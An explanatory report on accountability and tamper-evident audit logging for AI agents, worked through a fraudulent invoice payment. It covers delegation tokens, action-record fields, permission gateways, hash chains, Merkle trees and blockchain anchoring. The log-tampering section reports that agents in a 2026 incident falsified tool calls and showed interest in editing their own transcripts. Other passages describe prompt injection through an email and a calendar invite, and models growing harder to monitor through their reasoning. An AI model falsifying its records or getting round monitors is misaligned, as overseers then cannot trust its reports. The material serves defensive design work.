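The first two fields identify the issuer and the intended recipient. The clerk appears under `sub`, for subject, and the agent under `act`, for actor. If the payment system logs both, an investigator can see that an agent made the payment and whose authority it used. An application written for human users may log only `sub`, and the entry will again contain only `l.moreau`. RFC 8693 also allows tokens with no `act` field, which it calls impersonation. The recipient of such a token can't distinguish the agent from the clerk.

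The bank-check agent's token for the supplier database would have one `act` field inside another:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://suppliers.manufacturer.example",
  "sub": "l.moreau",
  "scope": "suppliers:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "bank-check-01",
    "act": { "sub": "ap-agent-01" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the agent making the request, and the inner one identifies the agent that passed it the work. In the invoice trace, the bank-check agent approved the new account without opening the supplier's file. The identity provider's log could corroborate this independently of the harness, because an agent that never looked anything up would not have requested this token.

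### Where the chain stops

The payment token doesn't mention the bank-check agent, although that agent's mistaken reply led to the payment. Surapani and colleagues distinguish a graph of who passed authority to whom from a graph of where information came from. OAuth tokens describe part of the authority graph. An investigator would have to search the trace for the fraudulent email and the mistaken reply, which belong to the information graph.

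Under RFC 8693, a token can record a longer chain of authority in any number of nested `act` fields, but the recipient must ignore the earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request. A payment system that follows the standard therefore can't refuse a payment because an untrusted agent took part two steps earlier.

Nested fields also record delegation as a single chain, but Surapani and colleagues note that delegation among agents can branch and merge. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* adds that an agent may act for several people within one task. If the invoice agent combined requests from three clerks into one payment run, a token with one `sub` field could name only one of the clerks.

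The chain also depends on every agent asking for a new token. If the invoice agent gave its payment token to another agent, the payment system would still log `ap-agent-01`. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), a protocol that ties a token to a secret key that the sender must prove it holds. This prevents a thief who has only the token from using it, but it doesn't prevent an agent from handing over both the token and the key.

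Identity specialists regard accountability across chains of agents as unfinished work. NHIMG, a group focused on software identities, writes that OAuth can support one actor working for another, but that accountability can fragment when agent A delegates to B and B calls C. WorkOS, which sells login software, tells developers whose systems depend on deep delegation chains to "expect to pioneer". NIST points to the Transaction Tokens specification, which is meant to carry the original authorisation along a chain of calls and narrow it at each step.

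Controls that check only a token's subject can fail after even a single delegation. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Entra access policies aimed at agent identities don't apply when an agent acts on behalf of a user, because the user is the token's subject. Blocking an agent with such a policy therefore works only when the agent acts under its own identity.

### The manager who clicked "approve"

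The finance manager doesn't appear in any of these tokens either. The request reached the payment system on the clerk's authority, but the manager approved this payment to this account, and the harness may have the only record of that approval.

The manufacturer could make the approval a condition of payment. NIST mentions an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets a program request a more specific permission than "create payments". After the manager approves, the identity provider could issue a token that is valid for one payment of €18,400 to one bank account and includes a reference to the approval. The payment system would then reject any other amount or account, and its log would link the payment to the manager's decision.

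The manager also has to understand the request. SpruceID recommends that any request for extra permission make sense out of context, so that someone can review it later. "Approve invoice 2207?" would not, because it leaves out the amount, the supplier, and the old and new accounts. Including those details might have prevented the fraud.

A recorded approval is weaker evidence of what a manager meant to authorise if the manager approves requests all day, because people learn to press "allow" to keep the work moving. NIST compares frequent approval requests to an attack in which criminals send login prompts until the victim accepts one. The post mentions one alternative under development, in which a person approves a "flight plan" of the agent's intended actions. This would interrupt people less often, but the harness would have to stop the agent whenever it left the plan.

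### NIST's questions and what followed

NIST raised many of these problems in February 2026, in the concept paper by Booth and colleagues for its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The paper proposed a project on agents inside organisations, with five areas of interest:

- identifying agents, so that access systems can distinguish them from people
- controlling what they may do
- linking them to the users who delegate to them
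- logging their actions under their own identities
- tracking where their prompts and data came from

It left out agents from untrusted outside sources, so a supplier's own invoicing agent would be beyond its scope.

On auditing, Booth and colleagues asked how agents could keep verifiable and "tamper-proof" logs of their actions and intent, and how to bind those actions to a human authorisation. Tamper-proof is a stricter requirement than tamper-evident. Intent may be the hardest part to record, since an agent's own explanation is weak evidence of it. They named six standards that the project might use.

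| Standard | What it does | Possible use in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Connects agents to tools, with OAuth for access | Reaching the supplier database |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issues limited access tokens | Letting the agent create payments for the clerk |
| OpenID Connect | Adds information about who signed in | Identifying the clerk |
| SPIFFE, with its software SPIRE | Gives running programs cryptographic identities | Proving that a request came from the invoice agent |
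| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across systems | Removing the agent everywhere when it retires |
| Next Generation Access Control | Stores access rules as a graph of users, objects and attributes | Limiting the agent to suppliers that the clerk handles |

SpruceID told NIST that OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and SCIM don't fully cover delegation chains. It proposed signed digital credentials that an agent would carry and any recipient could check. SpruceID sells such credentials, but it also suggested that NIST test them against ordinary OAuth delegation, which would be useful whatever the result.

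The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST published *Back to the Future* in August, completed its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse in September (NIST, 2026), and published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October.

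The NCCoE has also released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses "SI" (super intelligence) in place of "AI". The centre eventually plans to build working examples with commercial products and publish a practice guide, but it has not yet drafted the project description.

Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that government agencies also had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources from 2023 to 2026 and found few documented deployments that could reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated and let the person contest it afterwards.

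## What each action record must contain

The payment token in the invoice case identifies the clerk and the agent. It leaves out the email the agent had read, the rule that applied and the question on the finance manager's screen, so the action record must contain them.

*Agent Flight Recorder* proposes one of the more detailed action records. It treats each tool call, approval, request to another agent and change to an outside system as an action, and gives every action the same eight fields. The invoice would produce at least four records, one each for the supplier lookup, the hand-over to the bank-check agent, the manager's approval and the payment.

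### The payment in eight fields

The table shows the payment's record, filled in with invented details. A hash is a short code computed from a file or program, and it changes if the content changes.

| Field | What it holds | Entry for the payment | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The call the model proposed, with its inputs | `create_payment`, €18,400, new account, invoice 2207 | What the agent tried to do |
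| Policy evaluation | The rules checked, their verdicts and the policy version | "Invoices under €20,000", version 12: ask a person | Which rule was in force |
| Human approval | The approver, the time and the prompt shown | Finance manager, 14:01, "Approve invoice 2207?" | Who approved, and what that person saw |
| Execution | The exact command sent to the tool | `create_payment`, €18,400, new account | Which tool ran |
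| Effects | The result, the change or the error | Payment accepted, with a reference number | What changed |
| Context provenance | The sources the agent used, with their hashes, and whether it ran in a test or live system | Email, invoice, supplier's entry, bank-check agent's reply; live system | What the agent had read |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software, its tools and its add-ons | Harness, payment tool, no add-ons | Whether someone had changed the software |
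| Delegation provenance | The agent that requested the action, its own log entry and the authority it passed on | Empty | Whether another agent asked for this |

The intent and execution fields match here, but they can differ. If a malicious add-on in the harness changed the account number after the model made its request but before the harness sent the command to the payment tool, the intent field would contain the supplier's real account number and the execution field would contain the thief's. The effects field contains what the payment system returned, not the agent's description of it.

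The delegation provenance field is empty because the invoice agent made the payment itself. In the bank-check agent's record, this field would name the invoice agent and link to the request in that agent's log. An investigator could then trace a seemingly wrong answer back to the request. If the request was only to check whether the account number matched the invoice, the bank-check agent's answer was correct and the fault lay in the request.

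Any program that can write to the log can put a manager's name in the approval field, even if the manager never approved the action, so *Agent Flight Recorder* recommends a signature or token that ties the approver to that one action.

These fields would distinguish between most of the possible explanations for the loss. If the manager approved a summary that left out the change of account, the stored prompt would show it. If the bank-check agent compared the new account with the invoice, its record would list the invoice as a source but not the supplier's file. The investigator would have to open the email to find out whether it contained text addressed to the agent. A hash can confirm that it is the same email, but can't recover the email if the company has deleted it.

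A payment that appears in the payment system's log but has no action record could have been made by a thief with stolen credentials, or it could be a genuine payment that the recorder missed. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly does not guarantee completeness, so a missing record alone would not prove that the agent did not make the payment.

An investigator also can't tell from these fields which of two possible causes mattered. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that an audit trail can establish the order of events without showing that one caused another. Suppose the email contained hidden instructions and the bank-check agent also made a mistake. Both would appear under context provenance, but the investigator still wouldn't know whether either alone would have led to the payment.

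### Fields that other proposals add

Surapani and colleagues list seven kinds of information for an agent's log. Ojewale and colleagues propose a core of twelve fields for every stage from collecting training data to monitoring after deployment, with a free-form "details" field for anything specific to one event.

| What the investigator needs | *Agent Flight Recorder* | Surapani and colleagues | Ojewale and colleagues |
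|---|---|---|---|
| The person's instruction | No field | Invocation intent | Details |
| The call and its result | Intent, execution, effects | Tool inputs and outputs | Details |
| The rule and the verdict | Policy evaluation | Policy decision, with a risk score | Details, with waivers as separate events |
| The approval | Approver, time and prompt | Approval status | Separate event, with reasons and conditions |
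| What the agent had read | Context provenance | Provenance links | Details |
| The authority behind the call | Requesting agent and the scope it granted | Whole delegation chain, token contents and expiry | Actor |
| Versions | Hashes of software | No field | Identifiers for model, dataset and deployment |

The first two proposals use "intent" to mean different things. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses it for the tool call that the model proposed. Surapani and colleagues use it for the task or instruction that connects the call to a purpose a person approved, which in the invoice case would be the clerk's request to process the day's invoices. An investigator needs this second kind of intent to find out what triggered the payment and whose authority the agent was using.

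In their review, Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that the holder of a key signed something from proof that a person understood and intended a particular result. Existing cryptography provides only the first, so a signed copy of the clerk's request would not prove that the clerk intended a particular transfer. Proving intent remains an open problem because the model makes choices between receiving the instruction "process the invoices" and transferring money to one account, and those choices leave no cryptographic record. Surapani and colleagues suggest asking a person again before consequential actions, or proving formally that an action falls within the original instruction.

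Ojewale and colleagues' design is strongest at recording decisions that people made long before the payment. It logs approvals, waivers and formal statements of compliance as separate events, each recording who made the decision, the reasons, the systems it covers, any conditions and the supporting documents. Suppose the manufacturer normally requires a phone call before paying a changed account, but the head of accounts payable had suspended that rule for August because of staff holidays. The payment's own record might show only that no such rule was in force that day, whereas a waiver event would show who suspended the rule, why and until when.

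Its weakness for this purpose is the free-form field. If one developer writes `approved_by` and another writes `signoff`, a search for approvals will miss some of them. To address this, Ojewale and colleagues propose "profiles" that make extra fields compulsory in a particular sector. A profile for high-risk systems could also require an approval event before any deployment.

The manufacturer could combine the proposals by starting from the eight fields and adding the clerk's instruction, the main contents of the access token and the exact version of the model. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists hashes for the agent's software, tools and add-ons but doesn't mention the model, which the manufacturer can't hash if it runs on a provider's computers. Longer records cost more, and Surapani and colleagues identify the links between an action and its sources as the most expensive part to store and search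 at scale.

### Finding one record among thousands

Named fields also make a log easier to search. *Agent Flight Recorder* tests this on simulated agent activity with planted failures. In the main scenario, an agent reads a document containing malicious instructions and later takes a destructive action. The test compares the precision of lookups in named fields with that of keyword searches of a plain JSON log, where precision is the share of results that are correct.

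| Question | Precision of text search | Precision of field lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy check applied to the destructive action? | 0.013 (1 of 79 results) | 1.0 |
| Did another agent delegate the action? | 0.077 (1 of 13 results) | 1.0 |
| What sequence of events led to it? | 0 | 1.0 |
| In another scenario, which event involved the test system? | 0.5 (1 of 2 results) | 1.0 |

The text searches for the policy check and the delegation did find the right entry, but an analyst would also have to spend time on the wrong ones. Reading 79 entries is tedious but possible. In a log a thousand times larger, the same search could return tens of thousands. The failure to recover the sequence of events is more serious, because the plain log had no links between its entries and an analyst could not have restored them by reading it.

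The test probably exaggerates the advantage. The field lookup matched one rule by name, `destructive_command_check`, while the text search matched any mention of a policy check or guardrail. An analyst who knew the rule's name could have searched the plain log for that name instead, provided the log contained it. Plain JSON is also a weak baseline. The test did not include OpenTelemetry traces, which already link each step to its parent, or any established audit product.

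*Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges that its researchers wrote the queries themselves, used simulated failures and ran this part of the test only once. People responding to a real breach might ask questions the eight fields don't cover. The paper also attributes part of the improvement to the search software. Its measurements of recording time included a few logs from a real coding agent, but these contained no approvals or delegations, the entries an investigator of the invoice payment would most want.

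The result is still plausible given how the records are structured. An analyst can easily look up who approved payments to changed accounts in August if the approver and the account each have a field. If they appear only in a block of text, the analyst has to guess how each developer worded them.

### Writing the record with the decision

A well-designed record can still be wrong or missing if the software writes it separately from the decision. A payment program might decide in one place whether to allow a call, then pass a description of the decision to a logging function elsewhere. If a developer forgets to invoke that function on one code path, decisions on that path leave no record. If the function reconstructs the details, it may name the wrong agent or outcome.

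Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a permission system that avoids this. It sits between an agent and its tools, and a payment would pass through it as follows:

1. The agent proposes the payment and declares a purpose, such as paying a bill.
2. A policy engine outside the model checks the request against the company's rules.
3. The branch of code that allows or refuses the request also creates the audit record, from the same values for the agent, permission, purpose and reason.
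4. If the engine allows the request, it puts the record's identifier into a short-lived token and signs the token.
5. A gateway in front of the payment tool checks the token before it forwards the call.

Any payment that goes through the gateway therefore carries a reference to the decision that allowed it. Removing or replacing the reference invalidates the signature. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's example policy for a bank, a token lasts 30 seconds and covers one transfer, so an investigator would not have to work out which of many payments a decision covered.

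The same policy checks the recipient of a payment. The engine rejects a recipient that appears only in untrusted text, such as a document the agent has read, but accepts one that also appears in the user's instruction or another trusted source. In the invoice case, the new account number came from the supplier's email, so the engine would have refused the payment and recorded the reason. It would also refuse payment after a genuine change of account until someone entered the new number in a trusted source, which is roughly what a careful accounts department would want.

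The design keeps the record consistent with the decision, but the decision can still be bad. If the policy's author had marked the bank-check agent's replies as trusted, the engine might have allowed the transfer and accurately recorded why. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao accept that their system can't compensate for a source wrongly marked as trusted. They also assume that an attacker can't reach the tools by another route.

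Refused calls need records too, because they may be the only sign of an attack that failed. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a calendar assistant whose user asks for a summary of the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant tries to look up the salary and then to send an email, and the control software refuses both calls. The software doesn't need to recognise the invitation as malicious, because the calls fall outside the authority the user delegated and came from untrusted text.

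In this example, the record of a refusal contains the rule that matched, the sources that influenced the request and a redacted copy of its inputs. The user sees a readable version, because a bare "access denied" would give them no basis for choosing whether to confirm the refusal, approve the action once or narrow the assistant's permissions.

A record written when an agent decides to act can't contain the result, because the tool hasn't run yet. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes adding audit entries before a call, after it and when it fails. If the harness crashed just after sending a payment, the entry written before the call would survive, and somebody would know to ask the bank whether the money had left. If the system wrote entries only after successful calls, the company would have no record of that payment.

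### The dispute over the model's reasoning

Many models write intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or request a tool call. Experts disagree about whether this text belongs in an audit trail, even though it may appear to explain why an agent took an action such as paying an invoice.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities, includes recording an agent's reasoning (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Its companion report on managing agents divides duties between developers and the organisations that use agents. Under that division, developers should log how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. The report also cites a more cautious approach from Google, which records intermediate reasoning "where feasible". Yu likewise wants an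 audit trail to preserve both an action and the reasoning behind it.

The agent's reasoning would be useful in the invoice investigation because the eight fields describe what the agent proposed and did, but not what it considered and dropped. The reasoning might show that the agent thought of asking someone to ring the supplier, then decided against it because the email said the payment was urgent.

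*Agent Flight Recorder* deliberately leaves reasoning out and stores only the proposed action. Its grounds are practical:

- Reasoning text varies between providers and between versions of a model, which makes it a poor basis for records that people must compare years later.
- It raises privacy and intellectual property concerns.
- A provider's contract may forbid customers to log it.

Ojewale and colleagues share the concern about privacy and prefer metadata to raw text. Surapani and colleagues warn that a log containing complete tasks, reasoning and retrieved personal data would be a valuable target for thieves. In the invoice case, the reasoning could easily repeat the supplier's bank details.

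A deeper objection is that the reasoning text may not reveal how the model reached its decision. The evidence on this changed during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. OpenAI found this reassuring, because a model that can't easily shape its reasoning will struggle to hide things from anyone who reads it.

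In December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI researchers had already concluded in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. They studied two indirect measures of monitorability. Better basic training improved how well models perform without written reasoning, and later stages of training could increase how well they control what they write.

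An investigator can therefore use the agent's written reasoning to decide what to examine, but not to rule out a cause. If the agent wrote that the email contained an instruction to skip a check, the investigator should open the email to confirm it. If the reasoning never mentions the email's instructions, they may still have influenced the payment.

A company can store the model's reasoning separately, as it can with prompts, if its contract with the model provider allows it. Ojewale and colleagues suggest leaving only a hash or a redacted summary in the record. That would address much of the privacy objection, but text from different models would still be hard to compare. The harness and the tools can supply all eight fields even if the model writes no reasoning.

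## Making later changes to the record detectable

Detailed action records are useful to an investigator only if nobody has changed them. On the day the supplier rings, someone could open the log and change the question that the finance manager saw from "Approve invoice 2207?" to "Pay €18,400 to a new account?" The manager would then appear to have ignored a clear warning.

The agent, an intruder or the company itself might alter the record later. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that at least 20% of the agents they studied had shown interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% had falsified some tool calls as the transcripts recorded them. They found no agent that had succeeded in editing a transcript afterwards.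 An intruder who takes over a computer can change any file on it and copy any key stored there. The company has the most access, because it controls the computers, the keys and the backups, and it may have a motive to alter the record, such as winning a lawsuit.

### Three linked records

In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it. Part of the invoice agent's log might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

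```
no.  content                                    previous  own hash
41   bank-check agent: "details are fine"       9b20      3fa8
42   manager approved "Approve invoice 2207?"   3fa8      c61d
43   payment of EUR 18,400 accepted             c61d      70e4
```

If someone rewrites the question in record 42, the record's hash changes, perhaps to `e95b`. Record 43 still contains the old hash, `c61d`, so anyone who recomputes record 42's hash will find that the two don't match.

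Hash checks work only if the same record always produces the same bytes. If one program writes an amount as `18400` and another as `18400.00`, the hashes differ and the check falsely reports tampering. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) therefore treats a fixed format as a security requirement. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses a binary format with strict rules for ordering fields and encoding numbers.

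A plain hash chain won't expose every edit. The hash formula is public, so someone who edits record 42 can also recompute the hash of every later record. In *Halo-record*, an article on an open-source recorder for agents, Zorz (2026) points out that an operator could use this method to delete an embarrassing day's records and leave a file with no inconsistencies.

One defence is to make the hashes depend on a secret key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that checking software detected all 500 attacks on a keyed chain, including attempts to forge a record and update the next record's link to match. The attacker didn't have the key, whereas a company that wants to rewrite its own log does. The logs were only ten records long, and the deletions always removed a record from the middle.

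### What an intruder can still write

A key stored on the logging computer is also available to an intruder who takes that computer over. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, reduced the damage by changing the key after every entry. A trusted computer elsewhere knows the starting key, and the logging computer repeats three steps:

1. It uses the current key to authenticate the new entry.
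2. It puts the key through a one-way function to produce the next key.
3. It destroys the old key.

An intruder who breaks in at 14:30 finds only the key for the next entry and can't use it to recover the key that authenticated the manager's approval at 14:01. The trusted computer can recompute every key from the starting one and check the whole log. The intruder can still delete old entries, but the trusted computer will detect the deletion the next time it receives the log.

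Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect entries written after the takeover, because the intruder can then make the computer record anything, using valid keys. *Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges the same limit. The limit also applies when an agent falsifies a tool call as the harness records it, as some did in the Hugging Face incident, because a hash chain would preserve the false version.

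If the connection is fast and reliable enough, Schneier and Kelsey recommend simply sending each entry to the trusted computer as it occurs. This suits a company's servers, which are nearly always online. But if the company owns both computers, an outsider still has to trust the company.

### The last record and the Merkle tree

In a hash chain, an edit to record 42 shows up in record 43, but no record follows the last one to expose a change there. *Agent Flight Recorder* tested this by tampering with a log of 10,000 records at ten positions, including the last two. The chain revealed edits and deletions at nine of the positions but missed those at the final record. This gap matters just after an incident, when the final record may be part of the evidence.

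They closed this gap by grouping records into batches and computing a Merkle tree over each batch. The software hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, called the root. For a batch of four records it looks like this:

```
                  root = hash(A, B)
                 /                 \
       A = hash(h1, h2)      B = hash(h3, h4)
          /       \             /       \
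        h1         h2         h3         h4
```

Changing any record changes the root hash, so every record has the same protection. Once the recorder has closed a batch and saved its hashes, even the final record will no longer match them if someone edits it.

A tree also reduces the data needed to prove that a record belongs to a batch. An auditor checking the third record can compute the root from just that record, `h4` and `A`. A batch of 100 requires seven extra hashes. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimated that a hash chain might need 800 MB of data to prove that one event was in a log of 80 million, while their tree-based prototype needed 3 KB.

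Records in an unfinished batch are still unprotected. The test didn't cover this case because the log's 10,000 records filled exactly 100 batches. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) describes the same limit for checkpoints, which store a log's length and latest hash. A checkpoint reveals if the log is later cut below the recorded length, but it can't protect entries added after the checkpoint. The paper's design makes a new checkpoint on every pass through the agent's loop.

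### Two histories that both look valid

If the company holds the roots as well as the records, it can change the records and recompute the roots to match. It might keep the true log for its own review and give the court a false one in which the manager saw a clear warning. Each log would pass every check if examined alone. Security researchers call this a fork, because the two histories share a beginning and then diverge.

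To expose a fork, the company has to commit to one history before it has a reason to change it. Publishing a root somewhere the company can't alter is known as anchoring. The value that *Agent Flight Recorder* publishes for batch *t* is

R<sub>t</sub> = H(M<sub>t</sub> ‖ R<sub>t−1</sub>)

where H is the hash function, M<sub>t</sub> is the batch's Merkle root, R<sub>t−1</sub> is the value published for the previous batch, and ‖ means that the software joins the two before hashing them. The result is 32 bytes long and contains nothing readable from the log. If the company later produces the altered log, a verifier who recomputes R<sub>t</sub> will get a different value from the published one. Because each value depends on the one before it, removing a whole batch also breaks the sequence.

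The company has to declare in advance which published values are its own. Otherwise it could publish values for two versions of the record under different names and later present whichever version suited it. In the *Agent Flight Recorder* design, each recorder makes its identity public, for example in a signed statement. If two values are published for the same batch under that identity, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

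The researchers added the protections one at a time. The table shows how often the verifier noticed each attack.

| Attack | Log without a chain | Hash chain | With Merkle batches | With outside anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping two records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

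There were no false alarms. These rates come from one run on simulated agent activity, and they mostly confirm that the software works as the mathematics predicts. *Proof of Execution* (2026), which describes another recorder for agents, reports 10,000 trials for each class of attack and says its figures "confirm the mechanism, not a security property". Its tests did not cover attackers who could forge a signature or break the hash links.

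### Time, storage and fees

The researchers also measured how long each record took to write, again adding one protection at a time. A microsecond (µs) is a millionth of a second. The 99th percentile is the time that only the slowest 1% of records exceeded.

| Configuration | Median time | 99th percentile | Bytes per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 |
| Structured record with eight fields | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 |
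| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 |
| With Merkle batches of 100 | 48.8 µs | 4,068 µs | 512 |
| With outside anchoring | 47.6 µs | 30,021 µs | 512 |

The full system in *Agent Flight Recorder* takes about 27 µs more per record than ordinary logging. The paper describes it as adding about 48 µs, but that figure includes the 20 µs the plain log already took. Most of the extra storage comes from the eight fields, and the chain and the batches together add only 36 bytes.

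A record takes longest to write when it completes a batch, because the recorder then has to build the tree and sign the value it will publish. That takes about 30 milliseconds, not counting the time to send the value over the network. A production system could do this in the background while the agent keeps working.

These figures come from a Python prototype on one computer. The simulated workload used a mix of tool calls based on public documentation, about 15% of which ran at the same time as others. The researchers also replayed five real sessions of a coding agent, where the full system added about 14 µs, but those sessions contained only 38 events in total. *Proof of Execution* measured about 800 µs to seal a record with a Merkle hash in its own prototype. That is far longer than the median above but still short compared with a payment request over the internet. The paper also warns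 that storing the text an agent reads can take 10 to 100 times as much space as the records.

Publishing each root costs money. An intruder can rewrite anything recorded since the last published root without contradicting it. Smaller batches shorten this window but increase the total fees, so the cost depends on how much exposure the company will accept. The researchers estimated the cost of anchoring 100,000 records on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and on a cheaper secondary network built on top of it.

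| Records per batch | Window of exposure | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a secondary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 1 min 40 s | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 500 | 8 min 20 s | $1,377 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | 16 min 40 s | $689 | $0.23 |

The cost estimate is based on the measured computing work of 100 transactions on a test network, converted to dollars using assumed fees and an assumed price of $2,500 for Ethereum's currency. It also assumes one record per second, so 100,000 records would cover about 28 hours. On these assumptions, anchoring on Ethereum itself would cost thousands of dollars a day unless the batches were large.

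The windows depend on the same assumption. An invoice agent that produces 100 records a day would leave a 100-record batch open all day, so the manufacturer would do better to close batches on a timer. Publishing a root every minute on the secondary network would cost roughly $3.30 a day, at about a quarter of a cent per root. Brömme suggests setting the timing by risk, with periodic batches for routine messages and immediate anchoring for events such as approvals and calls to outside systems. A payment to a new account would justify immediate anchoring.

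### Whom each method requires one to trust

A blockchain is only one place to put a record or its hash beyond the company's reach.

| Method | What the company does | Whom an outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Stores the records where nobody can overwrite them | The storage provider, and whoever could close the account |
| Signed digests | Keeps a signed list of the log files' hashes | Whoever holds the signing key |
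| Transparency log | Adds hashes to a public, append-only list | The log's operator, or the independent witnesses who check it |
| Timestamping authority | Obtains a signed statement that a hash existed by a certain time | The authority's key and clock |
| Public blockchain | Publishes hashes in a ledger that many computers maintain | That the network keeps running and doesn't reverse settled entries |

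Of these methods, only write-once storage prevents deletion as well as revealing it. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes in Amazon's cloud storage. In compliance mode, not even the account's most powerful user can delete a locked file or shorten its lock, and the only way to remove the file early is to delete the whole account. In governance mode, users with a special permission can override the lock. A company that tells an auditor its logs are "locked" should say which mode it uses. In either mode, an ordinary delete command can still hide a file behind a marker and report success, so an investigator should look for older versions.

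Amazon's CloudTrail, which logs activity in a customer's cloud account, produces a digest file every hour and signs it with Amazon's key. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, each digest contains the hash of every log from that hour and the signature of the previous digest. AWS says a checking tool works backwards from the latest digest and reports any period it can't validate. The customer can't forge the signature, so the digests are good evidence in a dispute with the customer, but they would be less convincing in a dispute with Amazon, which holds the key.

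A transparency log applies the Merkle tree to a public list. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes independent witnesses who countersign a new version of the list only after checking that it extends the version they last signed. One witness is enough to show that the operator hasn't removed anything, but it takes several to show that everyone sees the same list. Witnesses don't examine the contents, so they would countersign a list that included a false record.

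A timestamping authority is simpler. It signs a hash of the data together with the time, which proves that the data existed before then. Adams (2001), in *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, notes that an organisation may run such a service internally. An outsider would then have to trust the organisation again.

Blockchains don't remove the need for trust either. Dylan Yaga, a computer scientist at NIST, says users do need trust, "just not a trusted third party, like a bank". Many of the cheaper secondary networks also rely on a single operator to order transactions. *Agent Flight Recorder* says such an operator could delay an anchor, leaving records open to undetected changes for longer, but couldn't undo earlier anchors.

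All of these methods depend on someone checking the record. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log isn't tamper-evident if its operator knows that nobody will audit it. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda adds a working transparency log to a small web service in under 500 lines of code, and compares an unmonitored log to backups that nobody ever restores. Turning on CloudTrail's validation feature only creates the digests, so Amazon's customers have to run the check themselves.

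### The case against a blockchain for internal audit

Yaga, who co-wrote a NIST overview of blockchains, told Route Fifty (*NIST examines blockchain misconceptions*, 2018) that the overview argued against organisations using a blockchain where they don't need one. An internal audit rarely needs one. The auditors work for the company and already rely on its systems, and their main concern is that an employee, an agent or an intruder may have changed the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* proposes blockchain anchoring but says that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audit.

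A blockchain would add little for auditors, and it would bring fees, another signing key to protect and dependence on an outside network. It also wouldn't make the records more accurate. As Brömme explains, an anchor proves that a record existed in a certain form by a certain time and hasn't changed since. A compromised recorder may have anchored a false record within seconds.

Two companies that deal with each other regularly can also do without a public blockchain by agreeing in their contract on a timestamping authority or a transparency log. *Agent Flight Recorder* concedes that this may be cheaper and simpler. The argument for a public blockchain is strongest when companies have a dispute and haven't already agreed on anyone to trust. If the supplier accused the manufacturer of inventing the approval record after the phone call, a hash published on the day of the payment would disprove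 it, as would a timestamp from an authority that both sides accepted.

*Agent Flight Recorder* bases this comparison on reasoning about trust. It didn't build or measure any of the alternatives, so its tests don't show that anchoring on a blockchain works better than a signed digest or a timestamp stored outside the company.

### Showing one record and erasing another

An auditor may need to see the payment without reading the rest of the day's invoices. *Agent Flight Recorder* splits each entry into two parts. The hash chain holds a small record with the time, the tool's name and a hash of the full content. The content itself, including the account number and the manager's question, is stored separately, and each entry has its own encryption key.

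The software derives these keys from a master secret with a one-way function called HKDF:

```
batch key  = HKDF(master secret, batch identifier)
record key = HKDF(batch key, record identifier)
```

The company gives the auditor the key for the payment record. The auditor decrypts the content, checks it against the hash in the chain and verifies that the record belongs to the published batch. The auditor can't use one record's key to work out another's. Even without a key, the auditor can confirm that a record is authentic and see that `create_payment` ran at 14:02.

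An auditor needs the company's cooperation to read a record, because the company can refuse to release the record key and leave the auditor with only the hash. If a court orders the company to hand over a batch key, the recipient can decrypt every record in that batch.

Schneier and Kelsey had already proposed a separate key for each entry, with access based on the entry's type. An auditor allowed to read payments would ask the trusted computer for the key to a payment entry. If the auditor falsely described a personnel entry as a payment, the key returned wouldn't open it, because the correct key is calculated partly from the entry's true type.

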